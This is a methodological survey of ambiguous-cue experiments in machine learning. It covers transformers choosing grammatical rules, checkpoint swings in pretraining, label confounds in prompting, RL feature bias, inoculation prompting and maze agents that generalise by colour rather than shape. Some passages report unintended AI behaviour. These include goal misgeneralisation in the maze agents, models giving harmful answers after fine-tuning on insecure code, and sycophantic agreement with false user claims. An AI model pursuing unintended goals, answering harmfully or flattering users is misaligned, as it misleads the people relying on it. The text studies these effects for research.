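Ahuja and colleagues varied this training objective while keeping training long. They tested five objectives on up to five tasks, with five seeds each and 300,000 updates on most tasks. In one of their examples, the statement, the instruction word and the question total 21 words and punctuation marks. A language model learns to predict all 21, while a network trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective, which the earlier studies used, learns to predict only the last ten, which form the question.

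| Study | Network has to predict | Training | Main-verb answers on conflict questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and Frank | The question | Early stopping | 0.03% (median) |
| Mueller and colleagues | The question | Early stopping | 7% (mean) |
| Murty and colleagues | Every word | Measured at early stopping | Under 40% (mean) |
| Murty and colleagues | Every word | 300,000 updates | Under 90% (mean) |
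| Ahuja and colleagues | Every word | 300,000 updates | About 76% (mean) |
| Ahuja and colleagues | The question, with a separate network to read the statement | 300,000 updates | No run reached 100% |

Only language modelling gave high conflict accuracy on all five tasks. Long training alone was not enough for the sequence-to-sequence networks on question formation. Five failed seeds would be weak evidence of this, because the success rate could still be as high as 45%. But Ahuja and colleagues also varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the width of the network, one at a time, and no sequence-to-sequence run succeeded on English questions. This gives 15 distinct settings, or 75 runs if each had five seeds. Treating those runs as one population lowers the upper bound to about 4%, though this is only a rough guide because the settings differ.

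Another result supports the same conclusion. Mueller and colleagues replaced the weights of large 12-layer models with random ones and trained the models for up to 500 passes through the data, compared with only 24 passes in Ahuja and colleagues' 300,000 updates. Yet the highest conflict accuracy any of them reached on English questions was 50%. Murty and colleagues would say that 12 layers is too deep, and depth may be part of the reason, but these networks certainly had time to change.

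Networks sometimes succeed without the language-modelling objective. Ahuja and colleagues also tried a single network that reads the statement and the question in order, like a language model, but learns to predict only the question. With 12 layers, three of its five seeds reached 100% on question formation. They also found the language-modelling advantage in recurrent networks. A two-layer GRU learned the main-verb rule when it had to predict every word, but not under the sequence-to-sequence objective. McCoy and colleagues trained all their recurrent networks under that objective, so their results reflect the combination of network and objective.

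The earlier finding therefore still holds for transformers that learn only to produce the question. They follow the first-auxiliary rule, and on current evidence longer training does not reliably change this. Language models seem to pass through the same stage. When Qin and colleagues trained them on the original data, every run scored 0% on conflict items when the training loss levelled off, and the runs diverged only afterwards. The general claim in Petty and Frank's title no longer holds, because the same kind of architecture can learn the main-verb rule from ambiguous questions under another objective.

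An early score shows which rule the network learns first, and a late score shows which rule it ends up with. Both are facts about how the network learns, so the late score is not automatically the truer one. Researchers who claim that a network prefers one rule should state which of the two they mean.

### Both rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues also investigated why a network can change its behaviour while its training accuracy stays at 100%. They removed selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate words to one another, and left the remaining weights unchanged.

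After 15,000 updates, one language model put the main verb's auxiliary first in 30% of conflict items. When the researchers removed attention heads to favour the main-verb rule, the remaining network scored 100% on these items. When they removed heads to favour the first-auxiliary rule, it scored 0% but still answered ordinary questions correctly. The full network therefore contained working versions of both rules, and its behaviour depended on the balance between them. The researchers could still find both versions late in training, when the full network had moved close to the main-verb rule.

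The researchers used 100 conflict examples to choose the heads, and this selection could itself have created the rules. To check, they applied the same procedure to untrained networks, where it failed. When they trained a network on data that included examples supporting only the main-verb rule, they could no longer find a version of the first-auxiliary rule. Ambiguous data therefore seems to preserve both rules in the network, which would explain why small changes late in training can change the conflict score so much. This account is incomplete, because networks with one attention head per layer scored well on conflict items without containing a clear version of either rule.

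### 81%, 0% and 81.7%

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that much larger models show swings similar to those in small networks trained on artificial sentences. The swings occurred during pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. The team used OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout pretraining.

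In one of their tests, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers count upwards: 8 − 7 = 1, then 1 + 1 = 2, then 192 − 189 = 3. The model must then complete 68 − 60. Arithmetic gives 8, and continuing the count gives 4. The prompt serves as the ambiguous training set, since both rules fit every solved sum, and the final question is the conflict item.

The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, where a token is a word or part of a word. At 2.19 trillion it scored 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it scored 81.7%. An experimenter who tested only the middle checkpoint would have concluded that the model copies surface patterns, even though the results from the checkpoints just before and after it suggest that it does the arithmetic.

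Wen and colleagues considered several dull explanations.

- **Evaluation noise.** The test has 494 questions, so the sampling error on a score of 81% is under two percentage points, and they averaged over four random selections of the solved examples. They also tested the checkpoints on ten common data sets, including mathematical word problems, and found stable scores.
- **Trouble with the answer format.** On this test, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two candidate answers instead of grading text that it wrote. A failure to follow instructions therefore could not have produced the zero.
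- **The choice of metric.** Accuracy can exaggerate a small change. If the probability of the right answer fell from 51% to 49% on every question, and the rival's rose from 49% to 51%, accuracy would drop from 100% to 0%. They therefore also plotted the difference between the two probabilities, and it swung too.
- **Jitter from single updates.** They trained one checkpoint for one more step, at several batch sizes and learning rates, and the probabilities barely moved. The swings must build up over many updates.

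These checks make measurement error an unlikely explanation for the swings. A closer control would give each checkpoint the same sums in shuffled order, so that the answers no longer count upwards, to check that it can do this arithmetic in this format. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

The cause is less certain. Wen and colleagues suggest that surface patterns and more general rules compete for limited capacity inside the model, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining determines which prevails. In a preliminary experiment, they continued training on text chosen to favour one or the other, and the model's behaviour stabilised in the intended direction. But a checkpoint that follows surface patterns on one test often does not on another, so it would be wrong to describe a whole checkpoint as being in a pattern-copying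 state. Even between two data sets of film reviews, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43. The four random selections varied only the prompts, so the results for each model still come from a single pretraining run.

These swings matter for any ambiguous-cue experiment that starts from a pretrained model. Training a model on computer code with security flaws can make it more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When Wen and colleagues trained successive checkpoints on such code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely. When intermediate checkpoints are available, the experimenter should repeat the study from several of them.

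### Fixing the plan before seeing the conflict scores

When scores vary by seed and by point in training, an experimenter who sees them before choosing which to report can find support for almost any conclusion. If a network has an independent one-in-five chance of scoring above 80% at each checkpoint, the best of ten checkpoints will exceed 80% about 89% of the time. When Mueller and colleagues trained mBART, a pretrained multilingual model, to form English questions, it chose the right auxiliary 59% of the time on average across checkpoints, but over 90% of the time at its best one. They reported both figures; the second alone would have overstated the model's typical accuracy.

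The remedy is to settle the following points in writing before computing any conflict score.

1. **Settings.** Choose the learning rate, depth and size of the network by its results on ordinary test items and single-cue controls. Mueller and colleagues chose the learning rate for their random-weight models by accuracy on ordinary items. If several settings pass, report the conflict scores for all of them.
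2. **Seeds.** List the seeds and run every one. Twenty is a reasonable minimum for a claim about what a network usually does, and a claim that exceptions are rare needs 59 or more. Drop a run only if it fails a control or an ordinary test whose pass mark was fixed in advance.
3. **Stopping point.** Set the length of training as a number of updates. Use a pilot run to find where accuracy on ordinary items levels off, then train several times as long. In Ahuja and colleagues' language models, conflict accuracy on questions was still only about 5% after 9,000 of the 300,000 updates.
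4. **Checkpoints.** Name the moments at which the conflict score will count. One should be the point where ordinary accuracy levels off and another the end of training, with the final score averaged over, say, the last ten checkpoints. Report the total variation beside it.
5. **Summary.** Define in advance what counts as following a cue, for example more than 95% of conflict answers. Report how many runs follow each cue and how many follow neither, and plot every run.
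6. **Changes.** If the scores are still moving at the planned end, extend training for every seed, not just the unfinished ones, and publish the results at both the planned and the extended stopping points.

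## Measuring what a pretrained model brings to the task

A pretrained language model may already associate one of the cues with an answer before it sees any ambiguous examples. Suppose an experimenter labels positive film reviews "good" and negative restaurant reviews "bad". Sentiment and topic predict these labels equally well, but in ordinary text "good" describes things people like. If the model then labels a positive restaurant review "good", the ambiguous examples may not have influenced its answer.

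Neutral labels remove only part of the problem, because pretraining may also have made sentiment a more familiar basis for sorting reviews than topic. Neutral labels matter most when a model answers in words. They matter less for a classifier, which usually gets a new output layer with random weights, so its labels start with no meaning.

Experimenters can give a language model ambiguous examples by fine-tuning, which changes its weights, or by prompting, which puts the examples in the input and leaves the weights unchanged. The same checks apply to both methods.

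1. Score the conflict set before the model receives any ambiguous examples. In a prompting study, leave the examples out. In a fine-tuning study, test the starting model.
2. Replace meaningful labels with neutral ones, such as digits or invented words.
3. Reverse the labels and repeat the test.
4. Vary the instruction. Try none at all, one that names neither cue, and one that names each cue.
5. Run the single-cue controls in the same format as the main test. If the main test puts 16 examples in a prompt, the controls should too.

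The figures below are invented and give the share of conflict answers that follow sentiment.

| Labels for positive and negative reviews | No examples | 16 ambiguous examples |
|---|---|---|
| "good" and "bad" | 95% | 97% |
| "1" and "0" | 62% | 88% |
| "0" and "1" | 38% | 64% |

With meaningful labels, the examples added only two points, so the 97% is almost no evidence of how the model learns from them. The digits also have some meaning to the model. Without examples, it gives the same answers in the bottom two rows and only the scoring changes, so the 62% reflects a mild link between "1" and positive reviews. Averaging the two rows cancels the effect of that link. Sentiment answers then rise from 50% without examples to 76% with them, so the model does lean toward sentiment, but much less than one would infer from the 97%.

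Reversal can go further than swapping digits. *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on arithmetic that follows a false rule, giving sums such as 4 + 6 = 12, and then tested them on word problems scored by the same rule. Models learn from ordinary text that 4 + 6 = 10, so a model that consistently applies the false rule must have learned it from the fine-tuning.

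### Sixteen examples for GPT-3

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, ran the ambiguous-cue experiment entirely through prompts. They tested the base version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and a version further trained to follow instructions. Each prompt gave no instruction and contained 16 examples, eight labeled "0" and eight labeled "1", in which two cues always agreed. The conflict set had 1,200 items, split evenly between the two ways the cues could disagree. The researchers averaged results over three random sets of prompt examples.

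The experiments covered four kinds of task. Each task set the data set's usual label against several rival cues, such as length, punctuation or the source of the text. The table shows the average share of answers that followed the usual label when it conflicted with a rival cue.

| Task | Usual label | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Positive or negative review | 89% | 97% |
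| Toxicity classification | Toxic or harmless comment | 46% | 46% |
| Inference | Whether one sentence follows from another | 32% | 66% |
| Question answering | Yes or no | 38% | 73% |

Both models strongly favoured sentiment. On the two tasks with pairs of texts, the base model leaned towards the rivals and the instruction-trained model towards the usual label. Si and colleagues suggest that the instruction training may have included similar tasks.

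They used neutral labels, put the examples in random order, and corrected for any general bias towards one digit. But positive reviews always had the label 1, and this correction cannot remove a specific link between "1" and positive reviews. Reversing the digits would have tested for such a link. A run without examples would also have been informative, but all their prompts contained 16 examples.

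### Could the rival cues have won?

Si and colleagues did not run separate single-cue controls, but in another condition they replaced half of the 16 examples with conflict examples labelled by one chosen cue. That cue then gave the right label in all 16 examples, while its competitor did so in only eight, which is no better than chance. This amounts to a single-cue control with the other cue varied independently, except that the test consisted only of conflict items.

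They also tried three kinds of hint alongside ambiguous examples: label words that named the chosen cue, an instruction to use it, and a short explanation after every example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1." The table shows how often the instruction-trained model followed six of the rival cues.

| Rival cue | Competing with | Ambiguous examples | Half conflict examples | Most effective hint |
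|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | Sentiment | 8% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Length of review | Sentiment | 1% | 24% | 72% |
| Final punctuation mark | Sentiment | 1% | 2% | 49.5% |
| Religion mentioned | Toxicity | 58% | 78% | 94% |
| Words shared by both sentences | Inference | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| First word of the question | Yes or no | 20% | 31% | 99.9% |

The model could follow the source of a review almost perfectly when the examples required it, yet it followed sentiment when both cues fitted. That is good evidence of a preference in the strict sense. The evidence is much weaker for punctuation. The model never followed the final mark in more than half of the conflict items, whatever the examples or hints, so it may have been unable to use that cue in this format. A run on reviews with no clear sentiment would help settle whether it can.

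The even result on toxicity with ambiguous examples is also open to question, because the model may have picked up toxicity poorly. When half the examples supported toxicity over its rivals, the instruction-trained model followed toxicity in only 57.5% of conflict items on average. A score near 50% with ambiguous examples is therefore weak evidence that the model was equally biased toward toxicity and its rivals.

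The last column needs careful reading because a hint can make the examples unnecessary. For the question's first word, the hint was "Question word?" with the labels "be" and "do", and a model could answer correctly from that wording alone. The 99.9% therefore shows only that the model could recognise the cue. It picked the cue up poorly from examples, as the 31% shows.

Averaged over all the tasks, explanations raised the instruction-trained model's use of the rival cues by 34 points, label words and instructions by 24 each, and conflict examples by 21. Changing the label words could therefore have slightly more effect than the direct evidence of eight conflict examples, which is a strong reason to test with neutral labels. Instructions did not help the base model, whose use of the rival cues fell by two points. Si and colleagues conclude that prompting may work partly by getting a model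 to recognise a task it has already learned, rather than by teaching it a new one.

This is also why the controls need the same format as the main test. A model fine-tuned as a classifier might detect punctuation perfectly after thousands of updates, but that would not show that the same model can learn to detect it from 16 examples in a prompt.

### Rewarding GPT-2 for positive and negative text

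In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to increase that reward. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) adapted Lovering and colleagues' design to this kind of training in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the openings of film reviews and had it continue them. A separate sentiment classifier rewarded positive text when the target cue was present and negative text when it was absent. A second setup used toxicity instead of sentiment.

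The cues were mostly short additions at the start of the prompt. In one task, the target was a rating above 5 out of 10 and the spurious cue was the word "review". Cruz and colleagues used description length, averaged over five seeds, to measure how easily GPT-2 could detect the spurious cue and the target. They then divided the spurious cue's description length by the target's, so a ratio above 1 means the target was easier to detect.

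| Target cue | Spurious cue | Ratio, sentiment setup |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 0.19 |
| Rating above 5 | "review" | 0.57 |
| "film" | "A" | 0.65 |
| "$", written after "#" when both occur | "#" | 1.33 |
| "$", written before "#" when both occur | "#" | 1.58 |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 |

When training was fully ambiguous, the average reward on conflict items rose with this ratio, meaning that GPT-2 tended to rely on whichever cue was easier to detect. The researchers found the same relationship with a larger version of GPT-2 and in the toxicity setup, where the ratios of four tasks ranged from 0.29 to 3.42. They plot the correlations and describe them as statistically significant, but give no coefficients.

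The top and bottom rows use the same two cues with their roles swapped, which is a good control for any effect specific to the target role. But Cruz and colleagues designed the count of spaces to be practically impossible to detect, so these two tasks are weak evidence of a preference. Without them, the sentiment setup has four tasks left and the toxicity setup has two. Even if reward and ratio ranked four tasks in the same order, there would be a 1 in 24 probability of that happening by chance.

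The original GPT-2 tended to write positive text, so the researchers started from a version already adapted to film reviews, which they describe as unbiased. This removes a general lean towards positive text, but not a link between a particular cue and positive text, and high ratings probably go with positive text in ordinary reviews. To check for such a link, one could reverse the reward, so that high ratings call for negative text, and also score the conflict prompts before training. Any link must have been fairly weak, since GPT-2 needed spurious-only prompts in 5% of its training data before it earned a high reward on them in the rating task.

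Their rule for discarding failed runs also misses some failures. They dropped runs that earned little reward on prompts with neither cue, where negative text is correct, so a model that always writes negative text passes. Something like this seems to have happened in the space-counting task when half the training prompts were spurious-only. Reward was high on spurious-only prompts but dropped sharply on prompts that contained both cues.

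### Spanish in capital letters

Recent fine-tuning studies often use data that teach a model two habits at once. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then showed both habits on unrelated questions. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out at test time, the model answered in English, often in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

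This method, called inoculation prompting, changes only the instruction and keeps the training answers the same. Inoculation in MSGS instead adds conflict examples, and concept ablation fine-tuning intervenes on a model's internal activity during training. The inoculation prompting design only partly resembles an ambiguous-cue experiment, because Spanish and capitals do not compete for a single answer. A model can respond in Spanish, in capitals, in both or in neither, so the experimenter has to report the rate of each separately.

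Tan and colleagues ran several of the checks. They applied the instruction to each habit in turn and repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They also studied the harmful answers that models can give after training on insecure code. An instruction that described the code's flaws made these answers rarer, but a similarly worded placebo that left out the flaws did not.

The experimenters tested prior associations most directly by creating them. They first trained Qwen to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers under one name or the other. "You are Bob" worked about as well as the explicit instruction about Spanish, though the name had no such effect before the first stage, and "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. Because the experimenters controlled the association, they could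 attribute the change to it, which a score from an ordinary pretrained model does not allow. The first stage also showed that Qwen could learn each habit separately.

However, an instruction that appears throughout training but not at test time is itself a cue, and a model might learn to use Spanish and capitals only when it is present. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested for this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* by repeating seven published setups with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, in place of the instruction. Before training, they confirmed that these sentences did not bring out the habits.

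In most setups, at least one irrelevant sentence weakened something the model would otherwise have learned. In the Spanish setup, irrelevant sentences instead strengthened both habits on unrelated questions. But the fixed instruction about one habit suppressed the other as well, and using thousands of rewordings brought back the wanted habit along with some of the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke conclude that part of the published effect comes from the change of prompt between training and test, and that the amount varies by setup. They trained only one run per condition, so individual comparisons are uncertain.

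They also note that the score before training is essential when an instruction already makes the model produce exactly the training answers. The model then has almost nothing left to learn from training, so the unwanted habit will be absent at test time, which can look like selective learning.

A model that rarely shows an unwanted habit has not necessarily learned the wanted one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested inoculation prompting on a set of questions about greatest common divisors, rebuilt to block shortcuts. The aim was for models to reject a user's false claim and give the right answer, but the method rarely produced such a correction.

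### The same cheese data after different reading

One objection to all these checks is that prior associations are part of a pretrained model's bias. Si and colleagues define a feature bias as a tendency to use one feature when a prompt supports two equally, whatever the tendency's origin. This is the right definition for someone who wants to know what a model will do with 16 reviews, because removing everything that pretraining contributed would leave a different model.

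The objection is weaker when an experimenter credits the tendency to the training procedure. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that the same procedure can produce different tendencies. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, an openly available base model, on different sets of artificial documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions.

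As a control, Li and colleagues tested model versions that had been trained on the documents and on general instruction data, but not on the cheese chats. These versions showed the intended values less strongly, so the ambiguous data had some effect. The results are averages over four training runs. However, the two evaluations they describe cover different subjects, whereas a choice between a cheap import and an expensive American product would put the two values in direct conflict.

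An experimenter who tested only one of these copies might have concluded that fine-tuning on preferences favours values about price. To support a claim about a procedure, experimenters have to apply it to several starting models and measure the change in each. The figures below are invented and give the share of conflict answers that follow sentiment.

| Starting model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
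|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 30% |

The scores after training suggest that model A tends to follow sentiment under either procedure, and that model B does so only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. The changes in score show the effect of each procedure. Supervised fine-tuning moved both models towards sentiment and reinforcement learning moved both away, although model A still mostly followed it. Two models are too few for a general claim about either procedure, and changes near 0% or 100% are hard to compare because the score has little room to move.

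*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* uses this design with three models of 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had pretraining meant to make them safer. Without inoculation prompting, the models gave harmful answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time after fine-tuning. With the strongest instruction, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.3% in all three, and placebo instructions reduced it less. The researchers report that the effect was the same across the models to within three percentage points. That margin is nearly half the size of the effect, so the study could have missed moderate differences between the models, but the fact that the rate fell in all three supports a claim about the procedure.

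Another useful starting model has the same architecture but random weights, as in Mueller and colleagues' study of question formation. It shows what the architecture and the procedure do without pretraining. However, it can fail the single-cue controls on natural text, and if it does, its conflict score doesn't show which cue the procedure favours.

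## A case re-examined, maze agents that seemed to prefer colour to shape

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an ambiguous-cue experiment in a video game. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent, a network that chooses actions, to move a mouse through mazes. The agent saw each maze as a picture and earned a reward only when the mouse reached a yellow diagonal line. The line's position changed from maze to maze, so the agent had to find it by sight. The line's colour and shape identified it equally well.

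At test time, Langosco and colleagues replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (102 trials). They concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than shape.

Langosco and colleagues presented the result as an example of goal misgeneralisation. DeepMind (2022) uses this term for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen even when the designers specified the training goal correctly. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the gem is the wrong goal only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

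Earlier work gave mixed evidence on whether agents prefer colour to shape. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained image classifiers on simple shapes whose cues all predicted the label, and every architecture relied overwhelmingly on colour. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), agents that learned eight shape words and eight colour words also developed a colour bias. Agents developed a notable shape bias only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. However, Tartaglini and colleagues cite earlier studies in which image networks sorted unfamiliar objects by shape rather than colour.

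### Lines that vanished from the picture

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) started from the original code and found a problem with the test pictures. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 mazes, shrinking erased the line about 50% of the time and the gem about 20%.

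The table shows how much this could matter, assuming that the two objects vanish independently. An agent that sees only one object is assumed to go to it, and an agent that sees neither is assumed to reach each equally often.

| Visible to the agent | Share of mazes | Agent that always follows colour | Agent with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 40% | Gem | Either |
| Gem only | 40% | Gem | Gem |
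| Line only | 10% | Line | Line |
| Neither | 10% | Either | Either |
| **Gem choices overall** | | **85%** | **65%** |

An agent with no preference would choose the gem about 65% of the time. The reported 89% has a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 94%, so uneven visibility probably does not explain the whole result. But the agent had a real choice in only about 40% of the mazes, so the 89% is much weaker evidence than it appears.

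Even the visible objects were only one to four coloured pixels in size, which is enough to show a colour but hardly enough to distinguish a diagonal line from a gem. The agent may therefore have had little shape information to use, and the test items fail the check that both cues are present.

The original drawings had two smaller flaws. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. Both would have made an agent that follows colour less likely to choose the gem, so they cannot explain why it did.

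### A cleaner maze and a baseline for accidents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares, so the objects stayed visible after shrinking. They redrew the line and the gem in identical pure colours, and removed dead ends so that neither object could block the way to the other. A training run took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents.

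The first agent trained on the yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The original finding was therefore not just a result of disappearing lines.

The researchers measured preference as the share of test mazes in which an agent reached one object before the other. However, an agent heading for one object may step on the other along the way. To find out how often this happens, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

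Langosco and colleagues used the same kind of baseline in another game, CoinRun, where they counted how often an agent hit an invisible coin by accident. For the maze, they instead excluded trials in which the agent had to cross the red line. This removes forced contact, but the agent could still touch the line by accident in trials where it could have gone around.

The baseline also helps with intermediate scores. If an agent aims for the gem in a share *q* of mazes and for the line in the rest, its expected share of gem choices is

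$$p = 0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

An agent that reaches the gem first in 65% of mazes is therefore aiming for it in about 75%. The 20% figure comes from testing one agent in one kind of maze, so it is only approximate for other agents and does not apply to the original game. A score well above 80% may mean that the agent is avoiding the other object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw such scores in some agents trained on a red line, and suggest that those agents may have treated blue and green lines as walls.

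The measure of competence was the number of steps an agent took to reach an object. Trained agents averaged four steps in ordinary mazes, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent that keeps this speed in the test mazes while heading for the gem is competently pursuing it.

### Yellow is red plus green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each one on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line and stayed competent, although several had no preference. So far, these results agreed with the original study.

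With a green line in place of the red one, many of the same agents now preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their competence. If agents simply preferred matching colour to matching shape, a green line should have attracted them no more than a red one.

The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. It receives each picture as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called channels, which record the amounts of red, green and blue.

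| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

In training, an agent could find the yellow line by looking for a bright patch in the red channel alone or in the green channel alone. Each property identified the goal as reliably as the colour yellow or the line shape did, so each was an additional cue. The original test could not distinguish a preference for yellow from a preference for brightness in the green channel, because the yellow gem was bright in that channel and the red line was not.

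On a black background, an object with a value of 0 in a channel is invisible to an agent that uses only that channel, so one can work out what such an agent would do.

| Channel used | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both | Gem | Red line |
| Green | Gem | Sees both | Green line |

An agent that uses the green channel goes to the gem in the original test because it cannot detect the red line, so it would appear to prefer yellow. When the line is green instead, the same agent detects both objects and appears to prefer shape.

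This explanation is incomplete for the agents that preferred the green line. The line and the gem are equally bright in the green channel, so that channel alone would not produce a preference. These agents must also have used shape, or something correlated with it, such as the number of bright pixels. They may have learned a good deal about shape. The original test could not reveal this because the red line was missing from the channel they used.

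The table also predicts that agents using the red channel would see both objects in the original test, and that some might choose the red line. With the game's usual textured backgrounds, few if any chose it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textures were the cause, because their colours are unevenly spread across the three channels, which can make an object stand out more in one channel than another. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more alike.

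### What a regression on channel choice leaves open

Ramanauskas and Şimşek next gave the agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line. Both lines have the right shape and the wrong colour, so the choice should indicate which channel an agent uses. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The researchers fitted a straight line to the two preferences and found that the first accounts for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75). They call the relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they expected.

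Measurement error can explain little of the remaining variation, because with 1,000 mazes per agent the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Some scatter should occur even if the explanation is correct, because agents that use the red channel see both the gem and the red line. Their choice therefore depends on how much they rely on shape, which the comparison of red and green lines does not measure.

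Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel would have chosen the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent may have learned a preference for the line shape and a weaker one for green.

The regression uses one choice to infer an agent's channel, then uses that channel to predict another choice. It does not directly test which channel the agent needs. A more direct test would be to set one channel to zero throughout the picture and check whether the agent can still find a yellow line. Agents that fail without the green channel but succeed without the red one would be using green.

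Another result does not fit the explanation at all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected no misgeneralisation, but when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued the line and half the gem. The yellow line looks the same as the training line in the red channel, so an agent that used only this channel would have no reason to prefer the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain the split. Perhaps some agents had learned to respond to red without green, which would make them sensitive to colour in the ordinary sense.

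### One agent in 512

To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line against a black background and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. White is bright in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to learn the task.

One pair was a white gem and a yellow line, again a choice between the right colour and the right shape, but only one of the 512 agents, Agent-439, strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly competent. A yellow line is visible in two of the three colour channels that show a white line, whereas a red line is visible in only one of the two that show a yellow line. The apparent preference for colour therefore depends heavily on which colours the experimenter chooses.

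If a kind of agent occurs once in 512 runs, a study with 100 seeds has about an 82% chance of missing it. But the researchers found their outliers by searching a large table of results after the fact, and such a search will always turn up something unusual. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all three preferences were close to even, and the researchers dismiss this example as almost certainly a statistical artefact. Agent-439's preference is harder to dismiss because it was strong over 1,000 mazes, although a single case gives only a rough idea of how common such agents are.

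### A later study that favours shape

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested colour and shape with a wider range of objects. Their training goals came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

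Each agent faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects were green or had one of two new shapes. The mazes were 8 by 8 squares, and each square took up 16 by 16 pixels of the agent's view, so the shapes were much larger than in the original study. Red, blue and green each used one channel, so no colour contained another, as yellow contains red and green.

Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, to predict which of two objects the agent will reach first. They then averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or a shape. Agents generally favoured objects with the shape of their training goal more than objects with its colour.

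This average comes from only the 12 agents trained on a single goal, and not every agent fits it. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young also fitted a model to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The model estimates how strongly each feature guides an agent's choices after training.

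| Feature of the training goal | Kind | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | Shape | 8.9 |
| Ring | Shape | 6.1 |
| Plus | Shape | 6.1 |
| Blue | Colour | 4.8 |
| Red | Colour | 4.5 |
| Diamond | Shape | 3.5 |
| Black | Colour | 1.6 |

The figure for black is low because the walls were black too, so colour was a poor way to find a black goal, and agents trained on black goals relied on shape instead. Including black therefore makes colour look weaker than it is when the goal stands out. The average strength in the table is 6.2 for shapes and 3.6 for colours, a gap of 2.5. Without black, the colour average rises to 4.7 and the gap falls to 1.5. Without the cross as well, the gap is about 0.6. Shape stays ahead, but much of its lead comes from the cross, which is a very strong shape, and black, which the agents could hardly use.

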